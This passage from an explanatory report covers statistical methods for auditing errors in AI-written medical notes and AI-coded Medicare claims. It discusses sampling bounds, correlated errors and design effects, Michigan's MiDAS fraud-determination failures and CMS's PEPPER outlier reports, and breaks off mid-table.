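For errors of different sizes, an auditor can use a limit that the statistician Norbert Gaffke proposed in 2005. Suppose reviewers score each note 0 for no fault, 0.5 for a moderate one and 1 for a serious one. To find the upper limit on the average score, the auditor adds one imaginary note with the worst score to the sample, gives all the notes random weights that add up to 1, and calculates the weighted average. The auditor repeats this with many sets of random weights and takes the 95th percentile of the results. If every sampled note scores 0, only the imaginary note adds to the average, and the limit is again about 3/n.

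Vlassis and Thomas proved in 2026 that Gaffke's limits have at least the stated coverage at every sample size if the draws are independent and the scores have a known minimum and maximum. In *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026), Abraham tested two-sided 95 percent intervals on scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 by enumerating every possible sample from 3,321 distributions. With 30 records, the usual Student's t interval covered the true mean only 31 percent of the time in the worst case. Gaffke's interval covered it at least 95 percent of the time and was on average only about 7 percent wider. According to *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (2026), the width of Gaffke's interval approaches that of the best large-sample intervals as the sample grows.

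An auditor still has to choose the method before seeing the results. When fewer than 30 sampled items have a nonzero result, *CleanScore* (2026), a method for auditing AI benchmarks, switches to an interval that does not depend on the shape of the distribution. *CleanScore* warns that picking the narrower of two valid 95 percent intervals does not give a valid 95 percent interval. Thirty is a sensible minimum but leaves little margin, since Frost and Tamura's upper limits still failed about 7 percent of the time, instead of 2.5 percent, at 32 expected errors.

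### Sampling dollars instead of claims

Accountants faced the problem of rare errors long before anyone used AI to write records. A company's books may contain thousands of correct entries and a few large overstatements, and an auditor who approves the books needs an upper limit on the total error. Around 1960 Kenneth Stringer, of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells, worked with the statistician Frederick Stephan to develop an early form of monetary-unit sampling, in which the auditor samples dollars instead of entries.

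The auditor lists the claims and keeps a running total of the amounts paid. If the total is $1 million and the sample size is 100, the auditor picks a random starting point in the first $10,000 and then selects every 10,000th dollar after that. Reviewers check the claim that contains each selected dollar. A $900 claim is ten times as likely to be in the sample as a $90 claim, and a claim of $10,000 or more is certain to be. For each selected dollar, the auditor records the taint, which is the overpayment divided by the amount paid. A claim paid at $200 that should have been paid at $150 has a taint of 0.25.

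The Stringer bound starts with the upper limit for a clean sample and adds something for each error. Let uᵢ be the upper limit on the error rate when reviewers find i errors, and rank the taints from largest to smallest:

upper limit = total paid × [u₀ + (u₁ − u₀) × largest taint + (u₂ − u₁) × next largest taint + …]

Martel-Escobar, Vázquez-Polo and Hernández-Bastida (2018), in *Bayesian Inference in Auditing with Partial Prior Information Using Maximum Entropy Priors*, give an example with a $1 million inventory and 100 sampled dollars. Of these, 94 have no error, four have taints of 5 percent, one has 10 percent and one has 90 percent. The bound starts at about $30,000 for the clean sample. The 90 percent taint adds $15,700, the 10 percent taint adds $1,600 and the four small ones together add $2,800, for a total of about $50,000. The point estimate is only $12,000. (The paper reports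 a bound of $43,950, but the formula it prints, with the usual Poisson approximation, gives the higher figure. The difference matters because the auditors in the example would reject the accounts if the error exceeded $50,000.)

The method assumes that no item is understated and no error is larger than the recorded amount. Berger, Chiodini and Zenga, in *Bounds for monetary-unit sampling in auditing*, tested it on artificial accounts with 1,000 repeated samples in each setting. In one series, 2 percent of 10,000 items had errors, and some of those items were entirely overstated. With samples of 100, the normal 95 percent upper limit covered the true error only 78 to 82 percent of the time, while the Stringer bound covered it every time. These figures exclude samples with no errors, about one in eight, and including them would have made the normal limit look worse.

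However, the Stringer bound is often far too cautious. With small taints, a 2 percent error rate and a sample of 100, it averaged nearly four times the 95th percentile of the estimates, which a well-fitting limit should be close to. A hospital that used it might reject an acceptable coding tool. A version of the bound that subtracts understatements can instead be too low. Its coverage fell as low as 68 percent when Berger and colleagues added understatements. This is a concern for AI coding tools, which can assign codes that are too low as well as too high.

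Monetary-unit sampling is a sensible way to audit AI-coded claims, because large payments deserve more attention. It is much less suited to auditing for clinical harm, because the amount billed doesn't limit how much harm an error can do. For example, an invented drug allergy in the note for a $90 visit could injure the patient.

### Accepting or rejecting a batch

An auditor who only needs to decide whether to accept a batch can use acceptance sampling, as in GAO's example of 2,500 typed questionnaires. The auditor chooses one error rate that would be unacceptable and another that would be perfectly acceptable, then sets how often a wrong decision would be tolerable at each rate. These choices determine the sample size and the maximum number of errors the sample can contain for the batch to pass.

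Suppose a hospital wants at most a 5 percent chance of accepting a batch in which one note in 1,000 has a serious fault, and considers one in 5,000 acceptable. Several sampling plans meet the 5 percent limit, but they differ greatly in how often they reject a batch with the acceptable rate.

| Errors allowed | Notes to review | Chance of rejecting a batch with 1 fault in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 45% |
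| 1 | 4,700 | 24% |
| 3 | 7,800 | 7% |

A "no errors allowed" rule needs the fewest reviews, but here it would reject a good batch nearly half the time. Staff who repeatedly see good batches rejected may stop taking rejections seriously.

Acceptance sampling assumes a random sample from a fixed batch, accurate reviews, and a useful response to a rejected batch. A factory can hold back a crate of faulty parts, but a hospital usually can't hold back notes because clinicians start relying on them within hours. It would have to recheck the notes or turn the scribe off. A passing result also doesn't show that any particular patient's note is correct. A million notes could include nearly a thousand faulty ones and still be within this hospital's tolerance.

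Auditors may also be tempted to calculate a limit after every batch of reviews and stop when they like the result, but ordinary confidence limits then lose their stated coverage. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) uses confidence sequences, which are limits that remain valid whenever the auditor stops, and combines them with simple arithmetic limits. For example, if reviewers have checked claims worth 30 percent of all the money and found overpayments worth 1 percent of that total, the full overpayment must be between 1 and 71 percent. When errors are rare, these arithmetic limits become useful only once reviewers have checked almost everything.

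### Simulations with Medicare payments

In a real audit nobody knows the true overpayment, so nobody can check whether the limit calculated from a sample is on the correct side of it. Researchers test this by taking a list of payments, deciding which ones are improper, and drawing thousands of samples. Because they know the total overpayment in the list, they can count how often the limit is correct.

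Edwards and colleagues proposed hypergeometric limits for Medicare audits in 2005. *On stratified sampling and ratio estimation* (2011) tested the more common methods on three real payment populations. One method multiplies the average overpayment by the number of claims, as in the $400,000 example in the previous section. Its lower limit was at or below the true total overpayment more than 90 percent of the time when overpayments were right-skewed, but less often than that, and sometimes much less, when they were left-skewed.

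Left skew is common when most claims are wrong and only a few are right. The ratio method, which estimates the share of dollars that Medicare overpaid and applies it to total payments, did even worse in this situation, with coverage far below 90 percent in all three populations. This happens because a sample can miss the few valid claims. If reviewers deny all 30 claims in a sample, the estimated share is 100 percent and the standard error is zero, as it is in a sample with no errors, so the contractor demands every dollar back. If 2 percent of claims are valid, this would happen in about 55 percent of samples.

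The 2011 paper also found that carelessly stratifying claims by payment amount can remove the protection that right skew gives providers. Limited stratification sometimes recovered more money while keeping coverage at 90 percent. The paper recommends simulating any sampling plan before using it, and considering hypergeometric methods when those based on the normal distribution fall short. I think this is right, and it takes little work, since the contractor has the payment data before it requests any records.

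Mohr (2005) reported more reassuring results in *Confidence limits for estimates of totals from stratified samples*. Mohr studied stratified audits of Medicare Part B, which covers doctors' services, using superpopulation models, which are probability models that generate many plausible sets of overpayments instead of relying on one. The confidence limits had coverage reasonably close to the target even when the overpayments were far from normally distributed, except when reviewers either allowed or denied all the claims in a sampling unit. AI errors could make a payment partly or entirely improper. An invented heart examination may raise a visit by one payment level, while an invented procedure makes the entire payment improper.

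Ekin, Musal and Fulton (2015), in *Overpayment models for medical audits*, built models for populations that include many all-or-nothing claims. The models assign separate probabilities to a claim being entirely proper, entirely improper or somewhere in between. Ekin and colleagues compared them with existing models on two kinds of payment population, checking how well each model fit the overpayments and whether it conformed to CMS's guidelines. Such models can show a pattern of overpayment as well as a total. When errors are rare, though, an auditor may have only two or three improper claims from which to estimate the shape of the whole distribution, so the result will depend heavily on the model.

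These simulations have affected real repayment demands. HHS OIG's *Medicare Contractors Were Not Consistent in How They Reviewed Extrapolated Overpayments* (2020) examined ten cases in which contractors handling appeals had overturned $42.0 million in extrapolated overpayments, $41.5 million of it because of simulation testing. Only three of the eight contractors that reviewed such appeals checked whether the lower limit was likely to hold 90 percent of the time, and one of them did so in every case. A provider's chance of avoiding an extrapolated demand could therefore depend on which contractor handled the appeal.

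In one case, a contractor sampled 55 claims and demanded $6 million. The statistician on appeal simulated overpayments from the amounts Medicare had paid and concluded that, at high error rates, the limit would hold only about 85 percent of the time. The appeals contractor threw out the extrapolation, and the provider's debt fell to less than $220,000. The criticism was fair, but throwing out the whole extrapolation seems out of proportion. The statistician could have used the same simulations to look for a lower demand that met the 90 percent target.

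HHS OIG told CMS to make the reviews more consistent, and CMS agreed, but OIG did not decide whether contractors should use the test. In its January 2023 instructions, CMS described limits based on the central limit theorem, the usual justification for the normal approximation, as "generally acceptable". It attributed any shortfall from 90 percent coverage to the theoretical assumptions behind such methods. This guidance probably makes it harder for a provider to defeat a demand by showing a small shortfall in coverage, but it does not make the limits more accurate.

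### When a rare error is also grave

A hospital choosing a scribe cares how much harm the scribe's errors do, and a few grave errors can account for most of the harm. Suppose 6 percent of notes contain an unsupported finding that costs $50 to correct, or $3 per note on average. Suppose also that one note in 10,000 contains another patient's drug allergy, and that each such error does $100,000 of harm on average, including the few cases where a patient is badly injured. That adds $10 per note, more than three times the $3 from the common errors.

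A random sample of 300 notes has only a 3 percent chance of including an allergy fault. In the other 97 percent of audits, the officer would estimate the harm at about $3 per note, and the normal upper limit would be only slightly higher. An exact method would avoid this false reassurance by giving a valid limit, but the limit would be too high for a hospital to base a decision on. With no allergy faults in 300 notes, their rate could still be as high as 1 percent, so the harm could be as high as $1,000 per note, which is 100 times the true figure.

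The officer can reduce the number of reviews by narrowing the search. If only 50,000 of a million notes add a new allergy to the patient's chart, all 100 notes with another patient's allergy should be among them. A random sample of about 1,500 of those 50,000 notes gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one fault. Sampling from all million notes would require about 30,000 reviews for the same chance. The hospital could also have software compare the new allergies in all 50,000 notes with the patients' earlier records, and have reviewers check only the conflicts.

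This works because the officer knows what the fault looks like. If the scribe left out an allergy the patient mentioned, the faulty note would fall outside the 50,000, and neither the smaller sample nor the software would find it. For a fault that nobody has thought to search for, the officer has only the random sample of all notes. Even if all 300 notes in that sample are clean, the fault could still affect nearly 1 percent of the million. A later section covers attempts to forecast rare failures of language models from their more common behavior.

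## Sampling theory: correlated errors

A simple random sample from a fixed list of AI-written records is valid even when errors share a cause, such as a template that adds a heart examination to thousands of routine visits. A common objection is that the formulas assume independent errors, so a sample of records with correlated errors cannot support any conclusion. This objection fails for simple random samples, but it has more force against audits that draw records in groups and against attempts to predict how the software will perform later.

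### Where the randomness comes from

Suppose a hospital has stored all of last quarter's notes. Each note either contains an invented finding or doesn't, and the audit can't change that. The only randomness is in which notes a computer picks for review. Statisticians call this approach design-based inference because all the probabilities come from the sampling design. In model-based inference, the randomness comes from "largely allegorical notions" such as an infinite population that supposedly produced the real one, as Aronow, Jang and Offer-Westort (2025) explain in *On the Foundations of the Design-Based Approach*.

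*Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) breaks design-based inference into three steps: describe the population, describe how the auditor samples it, and work out how the estimate behaves across all the samples that could result. For a simple random sample of n notes from N, the last step is short. Let Yᵢ be 1 if note i is faulty and 0 if it is sound, and let Sᵢ be 1 if the auditor draws note i and 0 otherwise. Each note has an n/N chance of selection, so the expected error rate in the sample is

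E[(1/n) Σ SᵢYᵢ] = (1/n) Σ (n/N) Yᵢ = (1/N) Σ Yᵢ

This is the true error rate, and no step depends on how one note's error relates to another's. The variance of the estimate is (1 − n/N) × V/n, where V is the variance of the Y values in the whole frame. V depends on how many notes are faulty but not on which ones, so shuffling the faults among clinicians, templates and dates would not change the estimate's precision. *Unifying design-based and model-based sampling theory* (2024) makes the same point more generally, explaining that the design-based approach takes the values in the population as given, without knowing their order.

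CMS takes this position in its 2019 instructions to Medicare's contractors. It accepts that claims from the same place, provider or period may resemble each other, but states that "correlations of characteristics in the target population do not imply dependence in sampling". Overpayments are fixed but unknown amounts, so finding one improper claim doesn't make another improper. CMS concedes that each draw slightly changes the chances for the next, because the contractor doesn't put claims back. The factor 1 − n/N corrects for this. When CMS revised the chapter in January 2023, it did not list this passage among its changes.

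CMS's argument also assumes that the result for one record doesn't depend on which other records are sampled or on the order of review. The manual doesn't discuss this assumption. Aronow and colleagues illustrate it with a hypothetical researcher who surveys three of ten historical rebel groups in Colombia about their membership. The survey works only if each group would give the same answer regardless of which other groups are surveyed and in what order. Reviewers of medical notes can break this assumption. A reviewer who has just seen five invented heart examinations will look harder at the sixth note, so its result depends partly on the rest of the sample. A hospital can reduce the problem by giving reviewers the notes in random order and having them reread earlier notes whenever they discover a new kind of fault.

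### When an auditor needs a model

Model-based inference treats the errors themselves as random events. An auditor might assume, for example, that the scribe has a 6 percent chance of inventing a finding in each note, independently of the other notes. If a template causes the errors in batches, the common objection is correct, because the model is wrong and its confidence limits will usually be too narrow.

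Auditors describing an existing population can usually avoid the risk of errors from a wrong model. *Discussion of "Calibrated Bayes, for Statistics in General"* (2011) reports that in 1983 Hansen, Madow and Tepping preferred design-based inference for reasonably large, well-designed surveys, because it avoids such errors and gives up little precision.

Some questions, however, require a model. *On the two-phase framework for joint model and design-based inference* gives missing responses, estimates for small areas and measurement errors as examples, and notes that design-based conclusions apply only to the population the auditor sampled. To draw conclusions about the 2,000 October notes without recordings, for example, the compliance officer has to assume something about how their errors compare with those in the other notes.

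### One bad clinician among a thousand

Suppose 1,000 clinicians each sign 1,000 AI-drafted notes in a quarter, and 1,000 of the million notes are faulty. The faults might be scattered, one per clinician, or a broken template might have spoiled every note of a single clinician. An auditor can review only 3,000 notes. The table shows the chance that the audit misses every fault, assuming reviewers recognize the faults they see.

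| How the auditor draws 3,000 notes | One faulty note per clinician | All faulty notes from one clinician |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the million | 5% | 5% |
| 100 notes from each of 30 random clinicians | 4% | 97% |
| 3 notes from every clinician | 5% | 0% |

In a simple random sample, each faulty note has a 99.7 percent chance of being left out. The chance that all 1,000 are left out is about 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or 5 percent, regardless of who signed them.

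When the auditor draws 30 clinicians, there is a 97 percent chance of missing the one with the broken template. In the other 3 percent of audits, all 100 notes sampled from that clinician are faulty, so the auditor finds 100 errors in 3,000 notes and estimates 33,333 faulty notes in total. The estimate is correct on average, because 3 percent of 33,333 is about 1,000, the true number. But any single audit would give the hospital an estimate of either zero or about 33 times the true number.

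Taking three notes from every clinician is a form of stratified sampling and is certain to catch the broken template. If the faults depend on something else, such as the brand of microphone in the examination room, this design does about as well as a simple random sample. It therefore seems the best of the three designs for a hospital that can reach all its clinicians' notes equally easily.

### The design effect

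Dorofeev and Grant's *Statistics for Real-Life Sample Surveys* uses the simple random sample as the benchmark for other designs. The design effect is that comparison expressed as a single number.

Suppose the auditor draws k clinicians and m notes from each. Let σ² be the variance of one note's result, and let ρ be the correlation between two notes by the same clinician. If faults are no more alike within a clinician's notes than between clinicians, ρ is about zero. If each clinician's notes are either all faulty or all sound, ρ is 1. When the auditor adds up one clinician's m results, the variance of the sum contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

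variance of the sum = mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²

Dividing by m² gives the variance of that clinician's average. Averaging over k clinicians divides it by k again:

variance of the estimate = (σ²/mk) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

A simple random sample of mk notes would have a variance of σ²/mk, if the frame is large enough to ignore the finite-population correction. The ratio of the two is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

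With 100 notes per clinician and a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 5.95, so the 3,000 reviews give about as much precision as 504 reviews in a simple random sample. Reviewers would probably not notice a correlation as small as 0.05. When ρ is 1, as with the broken template, the design effect is 100 and the 3,000 reviews are equivalent to 30. A simple random sample of 30 notes has about a 97 percent chance of missing a fault that affects one note in 1,000.

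An auditor can take fewer notes from each clinician and still keep some of the convenience of visiting fewer clinicians. All three plans below use 3,000 reviews.

| Notes per clinician | Clinicians | Worth when ρ = 0.05 | Worth when ρ = 1 | Chance of missing the broken template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 504 | 30 | 97% |
| 30 | 100 | 1,224 | 100 | 90% |
| 10 | 300 | 2,069 | 300 | 70% |

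None of this contradicts CMS's statement about correlation. Once the auditor has drawn a clinician, the next 99 notes come from the same person, so the draws of notes are dependent. The sampling units are the clinicians, and the auditor still selects them at random. But CMS also says the result is valid only if the auditor uses "the correct formulas for estimation".

A contractor that overlooks this condition can demand too much money. Suppose it draws 100 patients with 10 claims each and ρ is 0.3, so the design effect is 3.7. If the contractor treats the sample as 1,000 separate claims, its standard error will be too small by a factor of √3.7, or about 1.9. The lower limit, which should exceed the true overpayment in 10 percent of audits, would then exceed it in about 25 percent. The contractor can avoid the mistake by calculating the standard error from the 100 patients' totals. A provider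 that raises this objection on appeal has a much better case than one that points out only that its errors had a common cause.

### The next version of the software

W. Edwards Deming's *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (1975) divides studies by how their results will be used. An enumerative study estimates how many units in a frame belong to some class, for example to set a fair price for an inventory. An analytic study provides a basis for acting on the process that produces the units, to improve its future output. His examples of analytic studies include tests of drugs, insecticides and varieties of wheat. By these definitions, a Medicare repayment demand rests on an enumerative study, while a hospital deciding whether to renew its scribe contract needs an analytic one.

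Reviewing more of a past month's records does not turn a study of that month into a prediction about later ones. Deming (1941) pointed out that even a 100 percent check of last month's production is only a sample of what the same machines could have produced under the same essential conditions. Likewise, a hospital that reviewed every October note would still have to guess November's error rate, and if the vendor replaced the model on November 1, the November notes would come from a different model.

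Suppose a hospital reviews 3,000 random notes a quarter and finds error rates of 1.0, 0.4, 2.2 and 0.8 percent in four successive quarters. Each figure is accurate to within about half a percentage point. If the quarterly rates are normally distributed and the next quarter comes from the same process, the 95 percent prediction range for its rate is zero to about 3.9 percent. Reviewing all four million notes would barely narrow this range, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the differences between quarters.

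In the terms of the previous example, each quarter is a cluster, and the hospital has drawn only four, not at random. Nobody can sample from all future software versions, so the prediction depends entirely on the assumption that the next version will resemble the earlier ones. An auditor can defend that assumption for a small change to the formatting of notes, but after the vendor switches to a different language model, the hospital needs a new sample.

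### Small groups and an acceptable overall rate

A random sample can also support a conclusion that is correct for the hospital overall but badly misleading for some of its patients. Suppose the hospital tolerates 10,000 faulty notes in a million, or 1 percent, and 5,000 are faulty. A typical sample of 3,000 notes would contain 15 faulty ones, which gives a 95 percent upper limit of about 0.8 percent. The hospital correctly concludes that the overall rate is within its tolerance and passes the scribe.

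Now suppose 2,000 of the visits took place through an interpreter, and the scribe often attributes the interpreter's words to the wrong person. If 600 of the notes from these visits are faulty, their error rate is 30 percent. The sample of 3,000 would include about six of these notes, perhaps two of them faulty. An auditor who looked at this group separately would get a confidence interval for the error rate of about 4 to 78 percent.

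A hospital that suspects a problem with interpreters can draw a separate sample. About 280 of the 2,000 notes would be enough to estimate a 30 percent error rate to within 5 percentage points. Deciding which groups to check is harder, since a hospital can divide its patients by language, age, diagnosis, clinic and many other characteristics.

*Bayesian estimation methods for survey data with potential applications to health disparities research* (2023) notes that design-based inference can perform poorly with small samples and that models can do better. A model usually improves the estimate for a small group by borrowing information from other groups, which is reasonable when the groups have similar error rates. But the interpreter patients' records have a fault that hardly affects anyone else's, so a model that pulled their error rate toward the hospital's average would understate the problem.

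### Losses that arrive together

Two scribes with the same long-run error rate can expose a hospital to very different risks. Suppose Scribe A makes independent errors in one note per 1,000. In a quarter with a million notes, it averages 1,000 faulty ones and nearly always produces between 900 and 1,100. Scribe B also averages 1,000 faulty notes a quarter, but its errors all come from a bad update that causes errors in 100,000 notes in one quarter out of 100.

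In a typical quarter, a random sample of 3,000 notes from each scribe would contain about three errors by Scribe A and none by Scribe B. Both results would be accurate for that quarter. If a hospital chose Scribe B on this evidence, the bad update might come next month or not for 25 years. If each faulty note costs $50 to correct, Scribe A costs $50,000 every quarter, while Scribe B costs nothing until the bad update, when the hospital needs $5 million and enough staff to correct 100,000 charts.

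The sample would easily detect the bad update, since about 300 of the 3,000 notes would be faulty, but only at the end of the quarter. Reviewing a few notes every day, or right after each update, would limit the damage much better than a larger sample.

If one vendor supplies many hospitals, the hospitals may all have a bad quarter at the same time, and an insurer that covers them could not count on good results at one to offset losses at another. Buying from two vendors helps only if their products fail at different times or on different notes. A later section covers how often different language models make the same mistakes.

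### How one find can reveal the rest

A shared cause also helps the auditor. In the clinician example, a simple random sample of 3,000 notes will include about three of the 1,000 faulty ones. If the faults are unrelated, the hospital can correct those three, and about 997 remain. If they all come from one broken template, the sample has a 95 percent chance of including at least one faulty note, and a reviewer who traces its fault to the template can lead the hospital to the other 999.

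The sample often also contains a clue to the shared cause. It has about an 80 percent chance of including at least two notes with the broken template, signed by the same clinician. If the faults were scattered at random among 1,000 clinicians, two from the same clinician would be an unlikely coincidence. Reviewers therefore need to record the clinician, template and software version for every error, because the error rate alone doesn't show this pattern.

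Tracing the cause is easiest when the software inserts the same sentence each time. A language model may make a mistake only when a patient phrases something in a particular way, and then word it differently in each note. Finding the related errors would take more work, and the hospital could not be sure that it had found all of them. (The worked audit design later on includes a search of all records after a find.)

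### Michigan's automated fraud findings

A few automated faults at Michigan's unemployment agency affected tens of thousands of official records. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to identify people who had supposedly obtained benefits by fraud. MiDAS compared records and applied fixed rules; it was not a language model.

The best account of its discovery is a May 2015 memo to the US Department of Labor by H. Luke Shaefer, a University of Michigan professor, and Steve Gray, who ran a nonprofit that represented unemployed workers. Gerdes (2016) reprints it in *"Robo-Fraud" Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases*. According to the memo, when a claimant and a former employer gave different reasons why a job ended, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire. It then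 automatically found fraud if the claimant didn't answer within ten days or gave an answer that differed from the employer's. Sometimes it failed to record answers that had arrived on time.

Another fault was that the agency spread quarterly wages evenly over all the weeks. Employers reported wages by quarter, but claimants reported them by week. Suppose someone earned $6,000 in six weeks of work and was unemployed for the other seven weeks of the quarter. The calculation would show wages of about $460 in every week, including the seven in which the claimant had truthfully reported none. Shaefer and Gray describe an electrician whom the agency billed for more than $12,000 because of this error, taking $9,000 of that from his tax refunds.

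The problem also occurred in cases involving staff. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that it had reviewed 14,454 cases with some staff involvement and reversed 6,872 of them. In 72 percent of the reversals, or about 4,950 cases, it had originally averaged wages over a quarter. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* also describes a data-import fault that meant the system often accused people without all the necessary information.

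The people who uncovered the faults started from individual cases rather than a random sample. In 2014 Gray's organization noticed a rise in clients accused of fraud, and it learned about the automated system through their appeals. Shaefer and Gray then checked the state's figures in federal statistics and found that Michigan had recorded more than five times its usual number of fraud cases in 2014, although new claims were at a forty-year low. Fraud's share of overpayment cases had risen from about 10 percent to more than a third. In August 2015 the agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases by itself.

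Michigan's Auditor General published results from a sample of fraud findings in April 2016. Gerdes reports that the auditors reviewed 60 of 60,324 findings of intentional misrepresentation and concluded that in 46 of them the agency could have tried harder to reach claimants who had not answered its questions. These 46 findings concerned only 22 people, so the sample contained less independent evidence than 60 unrelated findings would. If the auditors chose the sample at random, a rate of 77 percent would leave little doubt that the problem was widespread, even if the sample was equivalent to only 30 independent findings. According to Michigan Public (2016), the Auditor General also found that only 8 percent of appealed fraud findings were upheld. That figure covers only people who appealed, and many others had never received a notice.

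The state's reviews show how much an error rate depends on which cases it covers. In January 2017 the Associated Press (2017) reported an error rate of 93 percent in cases that the computer had decided alone, after the state had reviewed 22,427 of about 53,600 cases. The agency then reviewed the cases in which staff had been involved. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives the final results.

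| Cases in the final review | Number | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by the computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Referred by the computer to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both groups | 62,784 | About 70% |

Applying the early 93 percent reversal rate to all the cases would have overestimated the number of reversals by about a third, even though that rate came from more than 22,000 reviewed cases. A random sample of a few hundred cases from the full list would have given a better estimate. A reversal also didn't always mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The state was refunding more than $20.8 million.

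The shared causes would not have hidden these errors from an early audit. If 85 percent of the computer's decisions were wrong from the start, and reviewers could recognize the mistakes, a random sample of five decisions would have contained no errors only about once in 13,000 audits. The agency could have discovered the problem in the first month. Instead, the discovery depended on people who had received a large bill and looked for a lawyer. A hospital has less reason to expect such complaints, because a patient may never read a note that describes a heart examination that didn't take place.

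## Billing data: finding outliers by comparing providers

Federal statistics on fraud cases supported Shaefer and Gray's suspicions about Michigan. Auditors can similarly use billing totals to spot possible problems with AI-written claims, and the totals are easy to check because the payer already has every claim. The auditor must first decide what counts as normal. Medicare's main report for hospitals compares each hospital with others, which works well for finding a problem at a few hospitals but poorly if they all share it.

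### Target areas and percentiles

Medicare pays for most inpatient stays according to a diagnosis-related group (DRG), a category based mostly on the patient's main diagnosis and any surgery. Many DRGs have two or three payment tiers. A secondary diagnosis can move a stay into a higher tier if Medicare classes it as a complication or comorbidity (CC) or a major one (MCC). A hospital may therefore earn more if its coders or coding software find one more qualifying diagnosis in the chart.

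PEPPER is a spreadsheet that compares a facility's billing in traditional Medicare with that of its peers. Ordinary short-term hospitals get one every quarter and other facilities every year, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* on the program's official website, PEPPER Resources. The report covers "target areas", the kinds of stay or service that CMS considers vulnerable to improper payment. For each target area, CMS counts the potentially problematic discharges and divides that count by the number in a larger comparison group.

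TMF Health Quality Institute's *Short-term Acute Care Program for Evaluating Payment Patterns Electronic Report User's Guide* defines the target areas for fiscal year 2017, when TMF produced the reports for CMS. In the sepsis target area, the numerator is the number of stays billed as sepsis. The denominator adds stays billed as kidney and urinary tract infections, because a stay billed as sepsis may turn out to be one of these. Another target area measures the share of stays with exactly one CC or MCC among all stays with at least one. This share is useful for checking AI coding tools because if a claim's only CC or MCC is false, the hospital has probably been overpaid. If a claim has three and one is false, the other two may still justify the payment.

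CMS then ranks the hospitals and counts any at or above the 80th percentile in a target area as a high outlier. Target areas that focus on coding also have a lower limit at the 20th percentile, because a hospital with unusually few complications on its claims may be failing to record them. Each hospital sees how it compares with others in the nation, in its Medicare contractor's jurisdiction and in its state. CMS tells hospitals to give the national comparison the most weight and the state comparison the least, since the state group is the smallest.

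Brundage Group's *Short-term Acute Care Hospital PEPPER* (2026) reproduces pages from one hospital's report. The pages cover surgical patients who stayed only one day, some of whom might not have needed admission.

| Quarter | Hospital's rate | National 80th percentile | State 80th percentile | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2024 | 17.4% | 22.3% | 17.7% | Not an outlier |
| July–September 2024 | 33.0% | 22.0% | 21.4% | High outlier |
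| October–December 2024 | 24.7% | 21.7% | 18.4% | High outlier |
| January–March 2025 | 28.7% | 21.6% | 17.3% | High outlier |
| April–June 2025 | 24.9% | 22.0% | 17.0% | High outlier |

One-day stays rose from 46 of 265 to 91 of 276 in a single quarter. The report suggests reviewing a sample of the charts and looking for patterns by DRG, physician or source of admission. Among the hospital's patients who had a heart valve replaced through a blood vessel, 70 percent stayed a day or less, compared with 49 percent in the jurisdiction. The billing data could mean that the hospital is admitting people it should treat as outpatients, or that its heart team is good at getting patients home quickly.

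To protect patients' privacy, CMS hides any count below 11. It also doesn't calculate a state or jurisdiction percentile if fewer than 11 hospitals there have reportable data. If a coding tool added a false diagnosis to eight of a small hospital's stays each quarter in one target area, and the hospital billed no other stays of that kind, the hospital's PEPPER would show a blank for that area.

### Why an outlier isn't an error

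PEPPER Resources states that the report "does not identify the presence of payment errors". The cutoff for high outliers is the 80th percentile, so about a fifth of hospitals will be high outliers in each target area even if every claim in the country is correct. The 2017 guide lists 26 target areas, so a hospital with reportable data in all of them would, on average, be a high outlier in about five.

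Hospitals also differ in the patients they treat. RACmonitor's *Understanding the PEPPER* points out that a hospital with sicker patients or more complex services can expect more claims with a CC or MCC.

Hospitals can also become outliers by chance, because CMS does not use formal significance tests to identify them. Suppose the national limit in a target area is 13 percent, and a hospital with a long-run rate of 10 percent has 120 stays in the denominator each quarter. In any quarter, it has about a one in seven chance of reaching the limit just because of which patients arrived.

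A hospital above a limit should therefore review charts before changing how it codes. TMF Health Quality Institute advises high outliers for complications to review stays with a CC or MCC, and low outliers to review stays without one. A Medicare contractor may also use billing comparisons to choose a provider to audit, but it needs a probability sample of that provider's claims before it can extrapolate an overpayment.

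### The pause and the relaunch

CMS developed PEPPER for short-term hospitals in 2002. State quality organizations began distributing it the next year, as part of a program to reduce payment errors. According to PEPPER Resources, CMS later extended it to other facilities, ending with home health agencies in 2015.

The reports stopped just as hospitals were starting to try generative AI. AAPC, a professional association for medical coders, says in *Policymakers Press Pause on PEPPERs* that the PEPPER website went down unexpectedly in late 2023. LeadingAge dates the formal pause to January 2024. CMS originally planned to resume the reports after the fall of 2024, and in July of that year it asked providers how they used them and what it should change. Revenue Cycle Advisor's *CMS relaunches PEPPER for short-term acute care hospitals* (2026) reports that a limited version appeared in August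 2025. The full relaunch for short-term acute care hospitals followed in December, and CMS scheduled reports for the other facility types between May and September 2026.

The Brundage Group example goes back to April 2023, so hospitals can now see some of what they missed. But a hospital whose new software began adding unsupported diagnoses in early 2024 would have gone well over a year without an official peer comparison that could have revealed the problem.

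### When every hospital makes the same mistake

Suppose hospitals' rates in a target area are spread evenly from 5 to 15 percent, and CMS flags the top fifth, those above 13 percent. Then every hospital installs the same coding tool, which adds an unsupported diagnosis to 4 percent of stays. The rates now run from 9 to 19 percent, the limit rises to 17, and CMS flags the same hospitals as before. A hospital that went from 10 to 14 percent is above the old limit but isn't flagged, because its percentile hasn't changed.

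The comparison is much more useful while only some hospitals have the tool. The next table assumes adoption is unrelated to a hospital's original rate.

| Hospitals with the faulty tool | 80th percentile | Users flagged | Other hospitals flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | – | 20% |
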